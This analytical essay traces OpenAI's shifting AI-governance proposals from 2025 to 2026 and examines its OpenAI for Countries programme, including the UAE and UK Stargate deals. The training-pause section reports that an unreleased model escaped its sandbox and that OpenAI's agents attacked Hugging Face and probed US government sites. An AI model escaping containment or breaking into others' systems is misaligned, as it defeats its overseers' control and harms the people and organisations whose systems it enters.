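On 13 May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping, Lehane said OpenAI would support a US-led global governance body with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Fourteen months earlier, he had wanted to place China alone in a tier cut off from American AI. He still valued the American lead, but now as a way to get other countries to accept common rules.

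In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another purpose for such a body in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They wrote that an international organisation should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", because companies and countries find it hard to escape the pressure to compete. They also gave OpenAI's first goal as building an automated AI researcher, and wrote that AI might do a significant share of the company's research by March 2028. OpenAI was thus proposing a way to slow AI development while working on the technology most likely to make slowing down necessary. Its defence is that researchers will need AI's help to work out how to keep AI under control.

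Altman's next version, in the Financial Times on 1 July, proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, assess capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". The forum would also guard against commercial pressure towards "unsafe racing", in a passage quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Access to American AI had also been a reward in the 2025 filing, but for choosing the democratic side. The forum would instead reward obeying safety rules, which a Chinese company could in principle do.

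The forum would have difficulty enforcing its rules. As SiliconANGLE points out, inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but outsiders see little of what happens inside a data centre. Altman offered the IAEA as a model. It operated through the Cold War, but it policed civilian nuclear energy while the United States and the Soviet Union went on building weapons. A forum with the same limits could supervise commercial laboratories without restraining a military race between states.

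By September OpenAI was also asking for binding domestic law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and for international agreement on when development should "slow or stop". He also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support. This reversed OpenAI's 2025 position on state laws. Lehane now hoped that similar state laws would form a national baseline for Congress to adopt. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had begun to set out this approach in June. He attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

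On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, work with safety institutes abroad. CAISI and the institutes would agree on how to measure capabilities and how to classify and report incidents in testing and after release, according to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*. American and Chinese officials had discussed that weekend notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

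Altman took the proposal to the Security Council two days later. He called for standards that would let countries compare evidence and check compliance, and said that no "person or company or country" should use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. In 2024 he had said that leading in AI partly meant "exporting the values that the technology upholds". The two statements are compatible if other countries are free to refuse those values, but he would not have used the Security Council wording in the op-ed.

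OpenAI continued to call for American leadership. Its September proposal has a section headed "The United States should lead", and Lehane argued that strong safeguards would help secure "lasting American leadership" because people must trust a technology before they adopt it. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI*, a newsletter published that summer, still called China the "biggest strategic competitor" and supported a national framework that would extend the American lead. It appeared a few months after Lehane had suggested inviting China in. A country can try to stay ahead of a rival while agreeing on rules with it, as the United States did in nuclear arms control, but only if the rival believes that the rules are not a way of holding it back.

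### The training pauses and the November limits

OpenAI also slowed down on its own. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) described the pause as covering only some training. In September, Altman discussed with staff whether rival laboratories might join a voluntary pause, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

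OpenAI paused training a second time later that month, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Condon dates the first pause to July, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

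These pauses are the best evidence that OpenAI meant its new position. If it had still thought that losing ground to China was the overriding danger, it would have had a strong reason to keep training. It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up by pausing. It decided what to stop and when to start again, and it would have faced heavy pressure to respond after its agents broke into another company's systems.

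On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that restraint apply generally. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI looks at AI through "three overlapping lenses: commercial, national, and human". The first two give reasons to keep building, because competition brings progress and choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. The third gives the reason for limits, which is that people should keep control of their own future. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give that up.

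They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they favour measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models.

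This resembles OpenAI's 2023 suggestion of a cap on the yearly growth of capability, but improves on it by tying progress to evidence of safety instead of the calendar. The earlier plan was stronger in other respects. It included an international authority that could inspect laboratories, whereas Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored the limit. Perplexity also depends on the test text, so laboratories would have to agree on that text before they could compare scores.

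Anthropic made a smaller but more definite commitment the same day. Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

### A plan that depends on Washington

President Trump had rejected a slowdown in September, telling reporters in the week of Altman's UN speech that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said, and promised to keep that lead. Condon reported, however, that Trump had just agreed with Xi to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety.

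Trump's reason for refusing is close to the one OpenAI gave his administration in March 2025, that America must stay ahead. But he thinks the lead is large, and a large lead supports the case for a slowdown, because the United States could slow down for a while and still be ahead. OpenAI is poorly placed to make this argument because it told the same administration that the lead was narrow.

The president's refusal does more damage to OpenAI's proposal for an international power to slow development than to its proposals for shared measurements and incident reports. Those two fit what he and Xi agreed, and CAISI could work on them. But CAISI belongs to a department that answers to the president, so it can hardly lead other countries towards a rule on when to stop if he opposes stopping. The administration did accept some oversight, and by October it was setting up its own system for policing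 developers of superintelligence, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. But a national system gives other governments no say in how fast American companies go.

OpenAI has tried to keep an option that does not depend on the president. Lehane wanted industry standards "with or without government support", and in September OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it was modelled on the American regulator of brokers and investment firms. Such a body could start sooner than a treaty, but it would expose its members to more antitrust claims like those already before the courts, and it would have no authority over Chinese laboratories.

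In July Xi promoted China's own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. He promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that observers see the organisation as a rival to US-led efforts. When OpenAI called for American leadership on standards two months later, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asked whether Beijing would be happy to let the United States define them. The proposals offer China membership but reserve leadership for the United States, its main competitor, and OpenAI has not explained why China should accept that.

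## How OpenAI for Countries works

In his 2024 op-ed, Altman asked Washington to draw other countries into a US-led coalition by offering them American technology. On 7 May 2025, OpenAI began making such offers itself through a programme called OpenAI for Countries. The programme extends Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had announced with President Trump that January. In the US, Stargate was a plan to invest $500 billion in computing capacity for OpenAI, starting with a site of nearly 1,000 acres in Abilene, Texas, according to OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025). OpenAI wanted to start abroad with ten projects in individual countries or regions.

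### What each side gives

OpenAI offers to help a government build data centres on its own territory and to adapt ChatGPT to the country's language and culture. It also promises to keep improving the security and safety controls for its models, and to raise a national start-up fund with local money and some of its own. The partner helps pay for the local data centres and invests in the wider Stargate project. At the launch, OpenAI (2025) described the Stargate investment as supporting "continued US-led AI leadership". Ten days later, OpenAI published a security paper specifying that partners commit to expanding Stargate in the United States.

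The US government coordinates the deals. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* reported that OpenAI works with the government to decide where the technology can go. Washington can stop a project by blocking the chip exports.

OpenAI also has a commercial motive. Axios thought expanding abroad would be one key to making the company's huge investments pay off. A more hostile opinion piece, the Financial Times' *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’*, argued that investors had grown wary of Stargate and that foreign governments offered a new source of revenue.

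### Two meanings of "democratic AI"

At the launch, OpenAI clarified Altman's term "democratic AI" with three examples: people are free to choose how they work with AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. All three concern the country where people use the AI. An outsider could check them, at least roughly, by looking at that country's laws and how its police use the software.

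The aims in the security paper are mostly about where the AI comes from. OpenAI wants to extend its technological lead, build a coalition that promotes "U.S.-built democratic AI", and keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. In its June 2025 paper, it wanted AI around the world to be "based on American rather than PRC technology". A government can use an American model to spy on its critics, though OpenAI tends to write as if American technology brought democratic use with it. Keeping the most advanced infrastructure in America also means that a partner country can have its own Stargate, but not the most advanced one.

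If American origin is what makes AI democratic, a lot depends on the state of American democracy. Within a week of the launch, Justin Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, questioned whether a close partnership with the US government was the best way to advance democratic AI when, in his view, democracy was faltering in the United States.

### What a partner controls

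A health ministry, for example, could run a local version of ChatGPT in a data centre that OpenAI helped to build. Patients' records can then stay in the country, which is an advantage over sending them abroad, and the ministry decides which clinics use the system and for what.

The ministry does not control the model, though. OpenAI allows no access to its models "without our direct approval". It also assesses the risks before each deployment of a new model, because some advanced models may be too dangerous to run at certain sites. A country could therefore pay for a data centre and still not get the newest model. OpenAI has a good security reason for these controls, since nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model, but they mean the company decides what the data centre can run.

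The country also needs Washington's permission for the chips. Sherwood News found it problematic that the US government would in effect approve another country's "sovereign" project. The Financial Times piece warned that partners would find out how little sovereignty they had once Washington decided to use access to technology as a weapon.

Keeping data in the country may not settle who controls it, either. Ferrari (2026), in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, cites a New York federal judge's order that made OpenAI give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations suing it. OpenAI could produce them because they were on its servers. Records in a foreign data centre would be harder for an American court to obtain, but perhaps not impossible if an American company runs the service.

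On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, and included them in the programme. A government can use them without a connection to OpenAI, which suits countries whose laws keep sensitive data at home. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) presented the models as a form of "soft power" and as an incentive for "swing states" to choose democratic over autocratic AI. The models give a government far more control than hosted ChatGPT does, but this also means OpenAI can do little to make sure that the government uses them democratically. OpenAI kept its most capable models closed, so a government that wants this control has to use less capable ones.

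### The United Arab Emirates as a test case

OpenAI announced its first agreement under the programme in May 2025, a week after President Trump visited the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The agreement centres on Stargate UAE, a computer cluster in Abu Dhabi that will draw one gigawatt of power. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI scheduled the first 200 megawatts for 2026 and promised to make ChatGPT available nationwide. The cluster is the first phase of a five-gigawatt campus built by G42, an Emirati AI company.

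The first phase will cost $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres and to cut its AI ties with China. The campus is in the UAE, but the two governments reserved its computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). These providers can still serve Emirati customers. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, expects the finished cluster to have enough capacity for every government agency in the country.

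OpenAI described the partnership as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". The UAE is a federation of monarchies. MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* notes that Freedom House and Human Rights Watch place the country among the worst for political rights, citing arbitrary detention and repression of dissent.

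The UAE does badly on OpenAI's own three examples of what makes AI democratic, and it fits "democratic AI" only if the term means AI from America. Its residents can use ChatGPT, but people who risk detention for dissent are not very free to choose what they ask it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so OpenAI's main local partner answers to someone whose job gives him an interest in surveillance. There appears to be no public evidence that the UAE has used OpenAI's models to spy on its people, but this arrangement is a poor safeguard against a government amassing control. The agreement also restricts free competition by reserving the computing power for approved companies and shutting out Chinese ones.

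OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded to this criticism in WIRED's *'Sovereign AI' Has Become a New Front in the US-China Tech War*. He said that working with undemocratic governments can push them towards liberal reform, and called this a bet that "engagement is better than containment". His answer is honest because it treats democracy in the UAE as something OpenAI hopes for. But OpenAI's announcement contains no political commitments by the UAE, so it is hard to see how anyone could tell if the bet had failed.

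A better defence is that the UAE would buy AI from another supplier if OpenAI refused. If that supplier were Chinese and had no rules against surveillance, OpenAI's rules might leave Emiratis better off, which would justify the deal but not make it democratic.

By July 2026 OpenAI was more open about the problem, acknowledging in its principles for national security and law enforcement work that some important American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". Strategic alignment could count in their favour but "should not decide the question by itself", and OpenAI might suspend or end a partnership over sustained misalignment. These principles do not cover schools or permit offices, and OpenAI applies them itself. It may also have a growing financial reason to stay in such partnerships. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee,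 2026) reports that Gulf funds were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

### What a local ChatGPT may leave out

At the launch, OpenAI promised each country AI "of, by, and for" its own needs. The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* asked what this would mean for questions about dissent, religious freedom or the rights of women and minorities. The question became more pressing in February 2026, when Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reported on plans for a UAE version.

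OpenAI issued guiding principles for the programme in September 2025 and published rules on localisation on 6 February 2026. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows a local version to change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI also rules out mass surveillance, persecution and large-scale manipulation in every deployment.

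These rules are much firmer than the launch promise, and they would stop a government from having ChatGPT quietly repeat propaganda. They still permit censorship, as long as the user can see it. An Emirati who asks about a jailed critic might get a notice that the law forbids an answer. According to Red Hot Cyber's summary of the WIRED interview, Kwon had earlier ruled out deleting information, and there was no sign that the UAE could modify the model itself. The rules about omissions and balance apply to products OpenAI provides directly to consumers, so they may not cover software a partner builds on its models.

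That gap has mattered more since 2 November 2026, when OpenAI signed four more agreements in Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a subsidiary of G42 will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools, and that the two companies will build products for large Emirati organisations. Under another agreement, OpenAI's models are being trialled to help officials check permit applications against government rules. The trial began with food imports and runs on chips inside the UAE, and officials make the final decision.

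### Britain's paused Stargate

Britain fits OpenAI's three examples far better than the UAE does, but its Stargate project has gone much worse. OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025 with Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale. They planned to install 8,000 AI chips in north-east England and perhaps 31,000 over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). The project was meant to give Britain "sovereign compute", which Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* describes as systems that process sensitive data within the country's borders.

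OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026, blaming the cost of energy and British regulation, particularly of copyright. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) noted that the company was also cutting back its spending plans before an expected stock-market listing. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reported that the government had few commitments it could enforce, because the project was based on a memorandum of understanding. The Guardian later found that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project, according to Stan's *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (2026).

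The UAE could offer money for Stargate in America and a builder controlled by its ruling family. Britain had expensive electricity and an unresolved public argument about copyright, a normal part of democratic politics. These cases suggest that money and energy affect where OpenAI builds more than a country's politics do, but two cases can't establish a rule, and OpenAI has planned data centres in other democracies.

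### The agreements in late 2026

By its own count, OpenAI passed its first target within nine months. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* listed eleven partner countries: Argentina, Australia, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Norway, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Malta, Singapore and Chile have since joined, bringing the total to at least fourteen. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer total. A separate education scheme includes four other countries: Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago.

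Only six of the eleven agreements involved new data-centre capacity, and some of those were tentative. In Argentina, OpenAI signed a letter of intent with a local energy company and expressed interest in buying capacity if someone else built it. In South Korea, it agreed with the science ministry to "evaluate opportunities". The Australian plan is more concrete. A local company, NEXTDC, is due to develop a A$7 billion campus in Sydney.

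Construction of Stargate UAE is continuing under threat of attack. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the country, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources say officials now expect to spread the later phases of the campus across the country and are considering putting some facilities underground. G42 says the work is going to plan. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still said the first 200 megawatts were expected in 2026.

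Agreements about software have moved faster. Estonia has ChatGPT in every secondary school, and OpenAI reports that more than 60 per cent of teachers use it weekly. The programme has shifted in this direction under George Osborne, a former British chancellor who was running it by January. He added education, health, skills, cybersecurity and disaster relief to what it offers. His argument also differs from OpenAI's at the launch. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) warns governments that they will fall behind countries that make better use of AI, and he does not mention democratic AI.

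Osborne is still pursuing data centres. In September he courted Canada, which he said had the energy and land for them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*). But the newest agreement, with Chile on 17 November, is mostly about training civil servants and advising start-ups. It is not binding and specifies no investment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). The US Commerce Department supports it through a programme that helps American AI companies win business abroad.

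### Dependence and sovereignty

Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, thinks that governments buying "sovereign AI" are buying dependence. In *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding* (Benaich, 2025), he points out that Stargate UAE relies entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure, and compares such arrangements to colonialism. He is right about the dependence, but the comparison with colonialism is weaker because these governments sought the deals and some bargained well.

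Their reasons are mostly practical. When Kwon presented the programme in Malaysia, he argued that few countries can afford to develop a frontier model (Fortune, 2025). Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that governments want "AI agency", the ability to make choices in their own interest, more than self-sufficiency, which most people consider out of reach. On that view, a country can depend on OpenAI and keep its agency if it has bargaining power and alternative suppliers.

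South Korea has bargaining power because Samsung and SK hynix make the memory chips that OpenAI needs. When they joined Stargate, the two companies planned to raise production to 900,000 wafers a month, according to OpenAI. In May 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced that OpenAI would commit more than S$300 million and open an applied AI laboratory in the country. In both cases the partner got OpenAI to invest or buy, whereas the launch plan called for partners to invest in Stargate.

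Finding an alternative supplier is harder. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) describes middle powers under pressure to choose between American and Chinese technology. OpenAI adds to that pressure when it asks partners to build on "democratic AI rails", and the American terms for the UAE ruled out the Chinese option. Governments that want to own their AI outright face another difficulty because, as Ferrari argued in July 2026, the best models they can download and keep are Chinese.
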